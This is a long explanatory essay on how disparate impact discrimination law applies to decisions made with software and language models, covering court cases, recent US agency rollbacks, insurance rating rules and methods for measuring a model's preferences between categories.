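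In the second row, the model approves everyone from North and 70% of those from South, so its preference for North is still 30 points and the gap between the groups is still 15. But the ratio is now above 0.8, only because approvals are more common overall. If we compare rejections instead, group B looks much worse off relative to group A than before, because the model rejects 23.3% of group B and 8.2% of group A, nearly three times the rate. The four-fifths guideline is useful for deciding which cases deserve a closer look, but a poor measure of how much a preference harms people.

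### Did the practice cause the gap?

The leading housing case is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). Texas distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas nonprofit argued that the state kept the city segregated by awarding too many credits in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs. In Dallas, about 92% of the units with credits were in census tracts where white residents were a minority.

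By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it also required what it called robust causality, which means that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff can't point to a policy of the defendant that causes the disparity. The nonprofit lost when the case went back to the trial court. It had relied on officials' general use of discretion, and the judge found that it hadn't isolated a specific practice that produced the disparity.

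The gap between the groups is (*a* − *b*) × (*n* − *s*), the difference in where the groups live multiplied by the model's preference for North. The lender didn't create the first factor, so it could argue that segregation causes the gap and that *Inclusive Communities* protects defendants from liability for disparities they didn't create.

That argument seems too strong. If the model treated the neighborhoods alike, the gap would disappear, however segregated the city was, so the preference is a cause of the gap, though not the only one. Duke Power hadn't created North Carolina's unequal schools either, but its diploma requirement still turned unequal schooling into unequal jobs. The causation requirement is more likely to defeat a claim when the defendant has no identifiable policy, as in Texas, or when other factors would produce the same gap without the policy. If the model also considered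 income, for example, and group B had lower incomes in both neighborhoods, part of the gap would remain after the lender removed the neighborhood.

### When the criterion is a district: the CHEZ case

In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case in which the neutral criterion was a neighborhood. Most residents of Gizdova mahala, a district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, are Roma. The electricity company, CHEZ, mounted its meters there on pylons, six to seven meters above the ground, compared with about 1.7 meters in other districts. CHEZ said it did this because people in the district had tampered with meters and made illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop there, complained that she couldn't read her meter to check bills she thought were too high.

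Nikolova told the Court that she wasn't Roma. The Court held that she could still rely on the EU's ban on ethnic discrimination, because she suffered alongside her neighbors from a measure aimed at a mostly Roma district. In the lender's example, the model rejects 210 of the 300 members of group A who live in South. On the Court's reasoning, those 210 could also object if the lender marked South down because most of its residents belong to group B.

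The district's mixed population didn't rule out direct discrimination either. It would be enough if the residents' ethnic origin had determined the company's decision. The Court left that question to the Bulgarian court but listed facts that suggested direct discrimination. CHEZ used the practice only in districts known to be mainly Roma. It had told Bulgaria's equality commission that most illegal connections were made by Roma. When asked for evidence of the tampering, it said the problem was common knowledge. It also raised all residents' meters, including those of people who had never tampered with anything.

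If the Bulgarian court found that ethnic origin hadn't determined the decision, it would have to consider indirect discrimination. The first question under EU law is whether an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The Court held that the disadvantage doesn't have to be especially serious or obvious, and it set no numerical threshold like four-fifths. The company can justify the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

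The Court accepted that preventing fraud and keeping the network safe were legitimate aims, and that a meter on a pylon is harder to tamper with. But CHEZ had to prove that people had tampered with meters in the district and that the risk persisted. The Bulgarian court also had to check whether less restrictive methods would work. Bulgaria's equality commission had argued that other electricity companies had returned meters to a normal height and used other techniques against fraud. Even if no other method would work, the practice would be unlawful if its harm to residents was out of proportion to its benefits. The Court indicated that the harm probably was out of proportion, because the practice stigmatized a whole district and made it very hard for residents to monitor their electricity consumption.

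Title VII has no separate step for this last comparison, so an American employer with a necessary practice and no equally effective alternative wins however large the harm, while a European one can still lose. The judgment also makes it harder to defend relying on a language model's impression of a neighborhood. If the model rates South lower because of what people have written about it, the lender is in much the same position as CHEZ when it appealed to common knowledge, and would need evidence about repayment.

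### Who answers when software applies the criterion?

CHEZ chose where to put its own meters, but an employer that screens applicants with software may not know which criteria the software applies, and the vendor that built it does not do the hiring. The employer remains responsible for its hiring practices, whether it wrote the software or bought it. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over automated hiring filed in 2023, concerns whether the vendor is responsible too.

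Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley claims Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software, not as his employer. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed this theory to proceed in July 2024. Mobley claims the software did part of the traditional work of hiring because it rejected some applicants and recommended others. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which suggested that no person had looked at his application.

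In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants over forty join the age claim as a group. Four of them had described experiences like Mobley's. According to the order in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, they had submitted hundreds of applications through Workday and been rejected nearly every time. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin grouped the claims because they share a central question, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over forty. The same evidence could answer that question for everyone, even if employers gave the software's recommendations different weight.

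In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims at all. Two federal appeals courts had reached that conclusion, according to HR Dive, but Lin disagreed. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so a higher court could still overturn the basis of the age claim later.

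Another ruling makes the case harder for the applicants. In June a judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, Law360 reports. Workday says publicly that it tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, but the applicants can't use the results to check that claim.

On June 22, Lin ruled on claims under California law, which also covers companies that act on an employer's behalf. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be liable under this law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. It doesn't matter that many applicants live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software in California.

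The same ruling concerned proxies for disability. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in an applicant's employment history as an example. Lin refused to strike these allegations because, according to Maatman and colleagues, she decided that an earlier order had allowed Hughes to add them. She did not find that Workday's software used such signs.

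Workday publicly replied that its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at traits like race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but not to a claim of disparate impact, because requiring a job qualification such as a diploma can still disproportionately exclude a group.

The applicants now want to sue as nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday argues that it is a software vendor and that recruiters at each employer made the decisions. It says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. The applicants' expert didn't analyze age because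 the data Workday handed over contained no ages. Workday also says that 112 employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 hadn't, and that applicants report the same rejections and silence from both groups.

This last argument is about causation. If applicants do equally badly where the software is switched off, the software probably didn't harm them. But Workday's comparison comes from the applicants' own declarations, and most people who send out hundreds of applications hear little back from anyone. Settling the question would require comparing selection rates by age with and without the features, which the existing data don't allow.

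The argument that recruiters make the decisions depends on how recruiters behave. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes automation bias, people's tendency to follow a computer's advice, and quotes a warning that a person without the time or skills to judge a case may "rubber stamp" the result. A recruiter who sees only the top 20 of 2,000 ranked applicants may choose freely among the 20, but in practice the software has rejected the rest.

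Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. So far, no court has decided whether Workday's software disadvantages anyone.

The Workday case may not settle much for companies that make general-purpose language models. Workday sells tools for screening applicants, so employers plausibly delegated part of their hiring to it. If a manager pastes resumes into a chatbot, the employer is still using a selection practice, but it is much less clear that the chatbot's developer has become the employer's agent. Housing advice raises a similar problem. The Fair Housing Act forbids steering, in which a real estate agent directs buyers toward or away from areas because of race or another protected trait. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can now search the property site Zillow from within ChatGPT, so a model can do part of a real estate agent's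 work without any agent being involved.

### What federal agencies have stopped doing

Private lawsuits like Mobley's matter more now because federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this kind of case. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, then stopped using the theory in their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

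On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, are unconstitutional. In the office's view, a disparity matters only as a way to uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The person suing must plead and prove that that particular practice caused the disparity, and must show that an alternative would work just as well. The four-fifths guideline may not remain in its present form. The EEOC was already planning to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, and the National Law Review reports that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action for November 2026.

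In January 2026, the federal housing department, HUD, proposed removing its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the matter to the courts. The change was still a proposal in August, and a supplemental notice from HUD (2026) reopened the comment period until October 9. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, notes that the proposal would remove HUD's burden-shifting test, so judges would have to decide without the agency's guidance when a claim can go ahead.

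By August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had also given up such cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission did so because it thinks cases without specific discriminatory intent exceed its authority and effectively force companies to base decisions on race.

The effect of these withdrawals depends on where the rule comes from. Title VII still contains the three-step test, and *Inclusive Communities* still governs the Fair Housing Act, because an agency can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. Rejected job applicants and people refused housing can still sue.

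Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money, disparate impact liability has existed only in agency regulations, and private individuals have had no right to sue under those regulations since 2001. So when the Justice Department removed the liability from its own regulations in December 2025, individuals could not bring those claims instead. In its August notice, HUD proposes the same change for the programs it funds.

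The June opinion also does not cover age discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that the Constitution treats age differently from race, so the same problems don't arise. Its argument therefore doesn't apply to the age claim against Workday, which 15,000 people have joined. It doesn't apply to state law either, which makes Lin's ruling on California law more important than it would have been a few years ago.

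A private lawsuit is still a weak substitute for an agency's investigation. Applicants rarely learn that software screened them, let alone how it scored people from other groups. Mobley's case has also taken more than three years to reach the question of who may sue together.

### Does the doctrine lead to racial balancing?

The federal agencies' main objection to disparate impact liability is that it makes employers discriminate. An employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal numbers can avoid one by making the numbers equal, and the easiest way may be to choose people by race.

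The North and South example shows why an employer might be tempted to do this. Approving 44 more applicants from group B would raise the ratio from 0.71 to just above 0.8, and would be much cheaper than studying whether living in North predicts good work. The Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 "essential" requirements for documenting such a study under the Uniform Guidelines. It adds that almost every employer is legally exposed, because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others.

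Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Firefighters who would have been promoted sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them because the city had discriminated by race without strong evidence that it would have lost the lawsuit it feared.

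A defender of the doctrine can read *Ricci* the other way, because New Haven tried to avoid liability by acting on race and lost. An employer who approves 44 extra people because they belong to group B breaks the same law, and Title VII expressly doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the case still shows that the threat of liability puts pressure on employers. That is fair, but one city's mistake doesn't show how many employers respond to the pressure by balancing and how many by dropping requirements they didn't need.

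Defenders of disparate-impact liability have those requirements in mind. In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, gives the examples of unnecessary degree requirements, credit checks, limits on how far an applicant may live from work, and AI reviews of resumes. Removing such a barrier helps everyone it excluded. If the employer stops using neighborhood as a criterion, members of group A who live in South also benefit.

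The two sides disagree most sharply about an employer that removes a criterion *because* of its racial effect. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that drops neighborhood to close the 15-point gap has discriminated against group A, although it now applies the same rule to every applicant. This is hard to reconcile with *Inclusive Communities*, where the Court said that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools and that being aware of race doesn't make such an effort unlawful. It is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because following its test means noticing the racial effects of job requirements and doing something about the unjustified ones.

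The office responds that the facts of *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, despite the lower courts' finding of no intent, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its tests on the day the law took effect. That may well be right, but the Supreme Court accepted that finding and still decided for the workers, so the decision is difficult to read as a rule for detecting intent.

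The defenders' position also has a weakness, because it needs a way to tell an unnecessary barrier from a useful criterion that happens to have unequal effects. If usefulness is too hard to prove, employers will give up good criteria or start hiring to balance the numbers from each group, as the critics fear, but if it is too easy, the diploma requirement at Duke Power would have passed. Neither side should object to an employer who drops neighborhood because it doesn't predict good work.

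## What reasons can justify such a criterion?

Under Title VII, an employer can defend a practice that causes a disparity only by proving that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress never defined business necessity, and courts have varied over time in how strictly they read the phrase.

### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court required a "manifest relationship" between a hiring requirement and the job. Under *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), an employer whose test had a disparate impact had to show that its scores predicted, or correlated with, important parts of the work. Albemarle had compared its employees' scores with their supervisors' opinions of them. The Court found this inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had used. It added that a worker could still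 defeat a job-related test by showing that another selection method would serve the employer equally well without a similar racial effect. Showing such a less discriminatory alternative is now the third step of the legal test for disparate impact.

In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama defended its minimum height and weight for prison guards as a proxy for strength. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the state hadn't specified how much strength the job required or shown that height and weight correlated with it. In *El v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2007), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded from these cases that an employer can't substitute common sense for evidence or defend a high standard by arguing that more of a good quality is always better.

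*Wards Cove* relaxed the defense in 1989. A practice now had only to serve legitimate goals "in a significant way" rather than be essential, and the worker had to prove that it didn't. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the burden of proof back on the employer and restored the meaning that business necessity had before *Wards Cove*. According to the Third Circuit, legislators could not agree on a more precise definition, and both supporters and opponents of a strict standard claimed victory.

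The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, chose a strict reading. In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), a case about a running test for transit police, it held that a cutoff score with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. Three years later the court upheld the test, reasoning that an employer may demand better than a 5% to 20% chance of success, so even this standard leaves employers some room. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion is closer to *Wards Cove* and would accept any reasonable way to serve a valid purpose.

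### Proving that a criterion predicts good work

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. The employer bears that burden on business necessity, and the worker bears it on an alternative.

Employers usually try to prove with a validation study that a criterion predicts performance. To find out whether living in North predicts good work, an employer could ignore neighborhood when hiring for a year and then compare how well the people from each neighborhood did their jobs. The study would need a sound measure of good work, which the employer in *Albemarle* didn't have. It would also need to include people whom the criterion would have excluded, because an employer who had hired only from North wouldn't know how applicants from South would have performed.

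The Uniform Guidelines also accept tests that sample the work, such as a typing test for a typist. That won't help an employer who wants to use neighborhood, because living in a particular neighborhood isn't part of most jobs. Such an employer needs data on how people performed on the job.

### A fire department that hired only residents

In *NAACP v. North Hudson Regional Fire & Rescue* (2011), the Third Circuit reviewed a preference much like the one for North. The department served five New Jersey towns and hired only people who lived there when they took the state's written exam. In 2000, the towns' population was 69.6% Hispanic, 22.9% white and 3.4% Black. In 2008, two of the department's 302 firefighters were Black.

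The NAACP's expert looked at protective service jobs, which include police officers and firefighters. Black workers held 37.4% of these jobs in the surrounding three counties and 20% statewide. The department would have had 121 Black employees at the three-county rate and 65 at the statewide rate. The department's own expert rebuilt its hiring lists for three exam years as if applicants from all three counties had been eligible. Between six and twelve Black candidates ranked in the top 35 on each rebuilt list, whereas none ranked that high on the actual lists.

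The fire department argued that residents knew the streets and could respond faster. The court agreed that speed and local knowledge mattered, but firefighters could move away once hired, and only about a third still lived in the towns. The department also argued that it needed Spanish speakers. The court found this plausible, but the department had no evidence that the residency rule produced more of them, and it was already recruiting bilingual candidates directly. A third argument, community pride, had nothing to do with the ability to fight fires.

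How strictly a court reads the defense can change the result. In *NAACP v. North Hudson Regional Fire & Rescue*, a federal trial judge in New Jersey provisionally found in April 2010 that the fire department's residency rule furthered legitimate business goals "in a significant way", the wording from *Wards Cove*, and lifted an order against the rule. Later that year the judge ruled for the NAACP because living in the towns wasn't a minimum requirement for any of the department's goals. The Third Circuit affirmed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

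The ruling hurt six Hispanic residents who had joined the case to defend the rule. One of them, ranked 21st, would fall to 189th once applicants from neighboring counties were counted. Several nearby towns had residency rules under a court settlement, so the six would face outside competition at home while still being shut out of jobs in those towns. The court said they "certainly have a point", but that it had no authority to let the department discriminate against outsiders to protect residents. Business necessity concerns what the job requires, so a criterion's benefit to another disadvantaged group doesn't count as a defense.

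### A forty-year-old conviction

Douglas El got a job in 2000 driving people with disabilities for a subcontractor of SEPTA, the transit authority in the Philadelphia area. Within weeks the subcontractor discovered he had a 40-year-old conviction for second-degree murder, from a gang fight when he was 15. It dismissed him because SEPTA barred anyone ever convicted of a violent crime. El argued that this rule disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants.

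Earlier cases were about whether applicants could do the work. El could drive, and the issue was whether he might harm a passenger. The Third Circuit adapted its standard to require that a policy accurately distinguish applicants who pose an unacceptable level of risk from those who don't. The policy doesn't have to be perfect, and if a simple rule is accurate enough, the employer doesn't have to consider each person's circumstances.

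SEPTA's evidence was weakest for people like El, who had gone about 40 years without another violent offense. Its experts relied mainly on federal data that followed prisoners for three years after release. One of them, the criminologist Alfred Blumstein, acknowledged that the risk falls the longer someone goes without offending, and that the remaining difference from people with no violent history "might be small". But he thought criminologists had no good basis for saying that the difference disappeared. The court held that even a small difference was enough for a job that involves being alone with vulnerable passengers.

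El showed that SEPTA had put little thought into the rule. He questioned eight of the people SEPTA had named as able to explain it, and none of them, including the person who drafted it, could say why SEPTA had chosen this policy. The court found this troubling but not decisive, because an employer can justify a policy under Title VII even if it wrote the policy carelessly. El lost because he hadn't hired an expert or questioned SEPTA's experts. If an expert had testified that the extra risk eventually disappears, a jury would have had to decide.

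An employer that adopts a language model without testing it could therefore still win by commissioning a good study after someone sues. But I don't read *El* as generally allowing employers to rely on weak evidence.

 

The court accepted a small difference because the passengers were unusually vulnerable and nobody had contested the figures. A small difference in repayment between two neighborhoods should count for less.

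### Housing and credit

A lender or landlord has no "position in question", so the defense takes a different form. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court compared the housing defense to business necessity but described it more loosely, as a chance for defendants to explain the valid interest their policy serves. HUD's regulation, which the agency has proposed to remove, is stricter and requires the defendant to prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The person suing must then prove that a less discriminatory practice could serve that interest.

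Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the federal lending rule, the test has long been whether a practice meets a legitimate business need that the lender can't reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from it.

Repayment is much easier to measure than good work, so a lender has less excuse than an employer for having no evidence for its criterion. But lenders, like employers, don't learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

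### Jobs, degrees and car insurance

New York's car insurance rules raise the same problem for occupation. In 2014 the consumer group NYPIRG found that Liberty Mutual would charge a high school graduate $2,169 a year and a college graduate $1,730 for the same coverage (Insurance Journal, *Group Urges New York DFS to Review Auto Insurers' Rate-Setting Practices*, 2014). An insurers' trade group told state lawmakers at a hearing that without accurate pricing, low-risk drivers would subsidize high-risk ones (Insurance Journal, 2014).

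After an investigation, the New York Department of Financial Services issued a rule in December 2017, explaining that insurers had not given enough support for using occupation or any convincing evidence for using education. Insurers may now use either factor only if they satisfy the department that the resulting rates aren't unfairly discriminatory. For occupation, they must show that each group of jobs is reasonably related to driving ability or habits. They may not consider income, even indirectly, and any difference in price must match the difference in losses.

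This rule differs from a disparate impact test because the insurer has to prove its case even if nobody has shown that the prices harm a protected group.

*Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (Shapo, 2020) gives the fullest version of the insurers' reply. Shapo, an insurance lawyer and former regulator, argues that insurance always sorts people by group, since no insurer can test how well each customer drives, and that a price difference is unfair only if it doesn't reflect a difference in expected costs. A factor has to predict losses, but nobody has to show that it causes them. A Florida appeals court took this view in 1983, when it rejected the state's attempt to ban sex, marital status and school achievement as rating factors. If a factor is accurate but socially unacceptable, Shapo argues, legislatures should ban it by name, as many have done with race.

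Other regulators have found evidence that New York did not find. An unsigned *Summary of Education/Occupation Studies*, filed with Oregon's legislature and favorable to insurers, reports that Maryland examined GEICO in 2006 and found that education and occupation were valid predictors of loss. New Jersey reached a similar conclusion in 2008 and saw no evidence that they were proxies for race or income. But Florida's 2007 report was highly critical, noting that white and Asian people were twice as likely as Hispanic people to have management or professional jobs. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) objects that job and education stand in for income and raise prices even for people with clean driving records.

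These findings conflict less than they seem to. If warehouse workers file more claims than nurses with the same driving record, mileage and address, Shapo's view allows an insurer to charge them more for that reason alone. New York's rule also requires the insurer to connect the difference to how warehouse workers drive. The insurer may be unable to do that if warehouse workers file more claims only because they can't afford small repairs themselves.

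Shapo's test is clear, and it protects careful drivers from paying for others. But it allows any factor that predicts accurately unless a legislature has banned it, even a close proxy for a banned factor. Shapo's claim that no state's insurance law includes disparate impact is also dated. The law firm Willkie reports that in 2021 Colorado barred insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate against protected classes.

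New York has since legislated as well. Insurance Journal's *New York Proposes Rule to Require Prior Approval of Auto Insurance Rate* (2026) describes a new law as prohibiting insurers from basing rates on occupation, education, homeownership or zip code. The statute, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition against the use of employment, education, homeownership, and zip code* (2026), is narrower. Since November 23, 2026, insurers may not use any of these as the "sole basis" for a rate, so an insurer that combines occupation with a driving record could argue that it complies. The law also lets insurers use groups of adjoining zip codes and offer approved discounts with an actuarial justification. The 2017 rule is stricter on occupation and education.

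### What a model's general impression is worth

A language model that rates North above South may be rating something other than how likely residents are to repay a loan. In the text it learned from, a "good" area might have good schools, low crime, expensive houses or lively bars, and none of these is the same as repaying a loan. Similarly, most people would call surgeon a more prestigious job than bus driver, but that is no evidence about who drives better and only weak evidence about who will pay the rent on time.

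Under *Dothard*, whoever uses the model's impression would have to name the quality the decision requires and show that the impression tracks it. The model's own explanation wouldn't be enough. A model can easily write that local applicants know the area and will stay longer, but North Hudson's lawyers offered similar reasons and lost for lack of evidence.

Scores can look sensible without anyone having validated them. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a much older model than today's, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The ratings had "face validity" because the top candidates generally had more experience and gave more polished interview answers. The study had a different purpose than validating the ratings, and it didn't compare them with how well anyone taught. A school district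 that relied on such ratings would have less evidence than the company in *Albemarle*, which had at least compared its test scores with supervisors' opinions.

A field is easier to justify when its predictive value has been measured. If a lender's records show that recent missed payments predict default, the lender has a good reason to give that field to a model. But the records don't justify how the model uses the field, since the model may give it far too much weight. The lender would need to validate the model's decisions with the prompt it actually uses, and again whenever the developer releases a new version.

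### What if the category does predict the outcome?

The lender's best defense is that living in North predicts repayment. Suppose that, among applicants with the same income and debts, people from North repay 10 percentage points more often than people from South, and that this holds within each group. The defense is then a good one, because courts applying the business necessity test mainly ask whether a criterion predicts what the business needs to know. A criterion can do so even if the difference between the neighborhoods results from past discrimination.

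Still, a 10-point difference in repayment doesn't justify a 30-point preference. The lender would have shown that neighborhood deserves some weight, but not that it deserves as much as the model gives it.

The criterion also has to predict the right outcome. Accurately predicting loan officers' past approvals would not justify a criterion if the officers were prejudiced, just as agreement with supervisors' opinions didn't justify the tests in *Albemarle*.

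Neighborhood is also a crude measure of any one person. The Third Circuit reads the earlier cases as requiring employers to measure the relevant quality accurately and directly for each applicant. If a lender can see how someone has repaid past loans, their address probably adds little. It adds most for people with no credit history. The statistical case for using neighborhood may therefore be strongest against applicants whom lenders have previously ignored, which is a difficulty for the view that accuracy alone justifies the criterion.

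Under the 1991 Act, business necessity is no defense to intentional discrimination, so an employer who chose the criterion in order to select by race can't justify it by showing that it predicts accurately.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

A company that uses a language model can look for an alternative by changing the prompt, removing a field, moving the cutoff or switching models, then rerunning the same cases, all in an afternoon. Looking for an alternative to older selection methods could mean designing a new exam.

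Suppose the lender runs 2,000 past loans with known outcomes through four versions of its system. The figures are invented.

| Version | Correct predictions | Ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current model and prompt | 80.0% | 0.71 |
| Same model, prompt that defines the task as predicting repayment | 81.0% | 0.78 |
| Same model, neighborhood removed | 79.6% | 0.82 |
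| Different model | 77.0% | 0.92 |

The new prompt is better in both respects, so the lender would have little excuse for refusing it. Removing the neighborhood lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, or eight loans. Suppose the two versions disagree about 100 loans, and the current one is right about 54 and the one without the neighborhood about 46. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven nearly half the time, so the lender couldn't show that removing the neighborhood had reduced accuracy. The different model makes 60 more mistakes than the current one, and that loss of accuracy is probably real.

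People disagree about whether a company must accept a loss like that. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, reports the argument that it need not, because if creditworthiness really is distributed differently in two groups, an alternative that narrows the gap by making worse predictions may fail to meet the lender's business objective. Sharma works for the online lender Upstart, but the argument has support in Title VII. The Third Circuit explains that, under Title VII, an alternative must serve the employer's goals as effectively as the challenged practice. Title VII also lets an employer prefer the applicant most likely to succeed.

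The opposing argument is based on what the company needs. Under *Lanning* and *El*, a criterion has to identify people who can do the job or who pose an acceptable risk. If the alternative model does that, defending the current model for its extra accuracy looks like the "more is better" reasoning that the Supreme Court rejected. Some rules also use softer wording than "as effectively". New York's guidance on insurers' use of AI, as Consumer Reports (2025) describes it, calls for an alternative that "reasonably meets" the insurer's legitimate business needs.

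The opposing argument seems stronger for a pass mark than for a loan. An employer with a pass mark has already decided that everyone above it is good enough. A lender loses money on each additional default, and 60 more mistakes in 2,000 could be expensive. A fair rule would probably ignore losses too small to detect and not require the lender to accept large ones, but the American standards give little guidance on losses in between.

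In practice, who has to search for an alternative may matter more. Under Title VII, the person suing must prove that one exists. El lost on this point too, because he had no evidence that another policy would have a smaller impact. Rejected applicants can't rerun a model they have no access to, even if the company could do it cheaply. New York's guidance instead requires the insurer to look for an alternative if its own assessment finds a disproportionate adverse effect. Consumer Reports wanted the state to require a continuing search. That makes sense for language models, since a new version could change both the disparity and the available alternatives.

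A search can also find nothing. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated otherwise identical applicants moderately higher if they had names typical of women or racial minorities. Rewording the prompt didn't change the general pattern, and neither did telling the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. The cutoff for passing may have mattered more. When only the top score counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. When the second-highest score also counted, white applicants passed more often, though the sample was too small for precise estimates.

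A company that finds a better version may still face the Office of Legal Counsel's objection to changes made for their racial effect. The lender could adopt the new prompt because it predicts repayment better, but it would have a harder time giving a nonracial reason for switching to the different model.

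## How can a model's preferences between categories be measured?

Before a lender uses a language model, there are no approvals to study. To find out whether the model prefers North to South, researchers have to ask it questions and look for a pattern in the answers. They ask it to rate each option, make it choose between two, or give it a realistic task and infer the preference from what it does. These methods can give different results.

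### Ratings, pairs and realistic tasks

Ratings take the fewest questions. Rating 100 neighborhoods from 1 to 10 takes 100 questions, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. But a model may give most neighborhoods a 7 or an 8, and the format of the scale can affect the answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text. These changes don't alter a question's meaning, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys.

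In a forced-choice test, the model must pick one of two options instead of rating each on a scale. This reveals small differences that ratings would hide, but it produces an answer even when the model has no preference.

Realistic tasks come closest to how people use models. Khan and colleagues took cover letters for technology jobs from a public dataset and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. They had models assess 600 such pairs, sometimes by comparing the two letters and sometimes by rating each separately. Here too, preferences were unstable across formats. Realistic tasks are also harder to interpret, because the two versions of a letter may differ in quality as well as style.

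### From paired choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known forced-choice study, *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each prompt presented the two options as observations about the world, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

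The researchers asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. About 9,000 of the possible pairs were enough for 500 outcomes, because the program that selected them concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in value or had rarely been compared.

They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. A higher utility means that the model tends to choose that outcome over others. Since models don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers used a random-utility model, in which each outcome's utility varies from one question to the next around an average. For an outcome *x*, call the average μ(*x*) and the variance σ²(*x*). If the variation follows a bell curve, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

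P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

Suppose a model chooses North over East in 16 of 20 trials, or 80%, and East over South equally often. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the two variances in each comparison add up to 1. Φ(0.84) is about 0.80, so North's average utility is 0.84 above East's, and East's is 0.84 above South's. North is therefore 1.68 above South, and the formula predicts that the model will choose North over South about 95% of the time.

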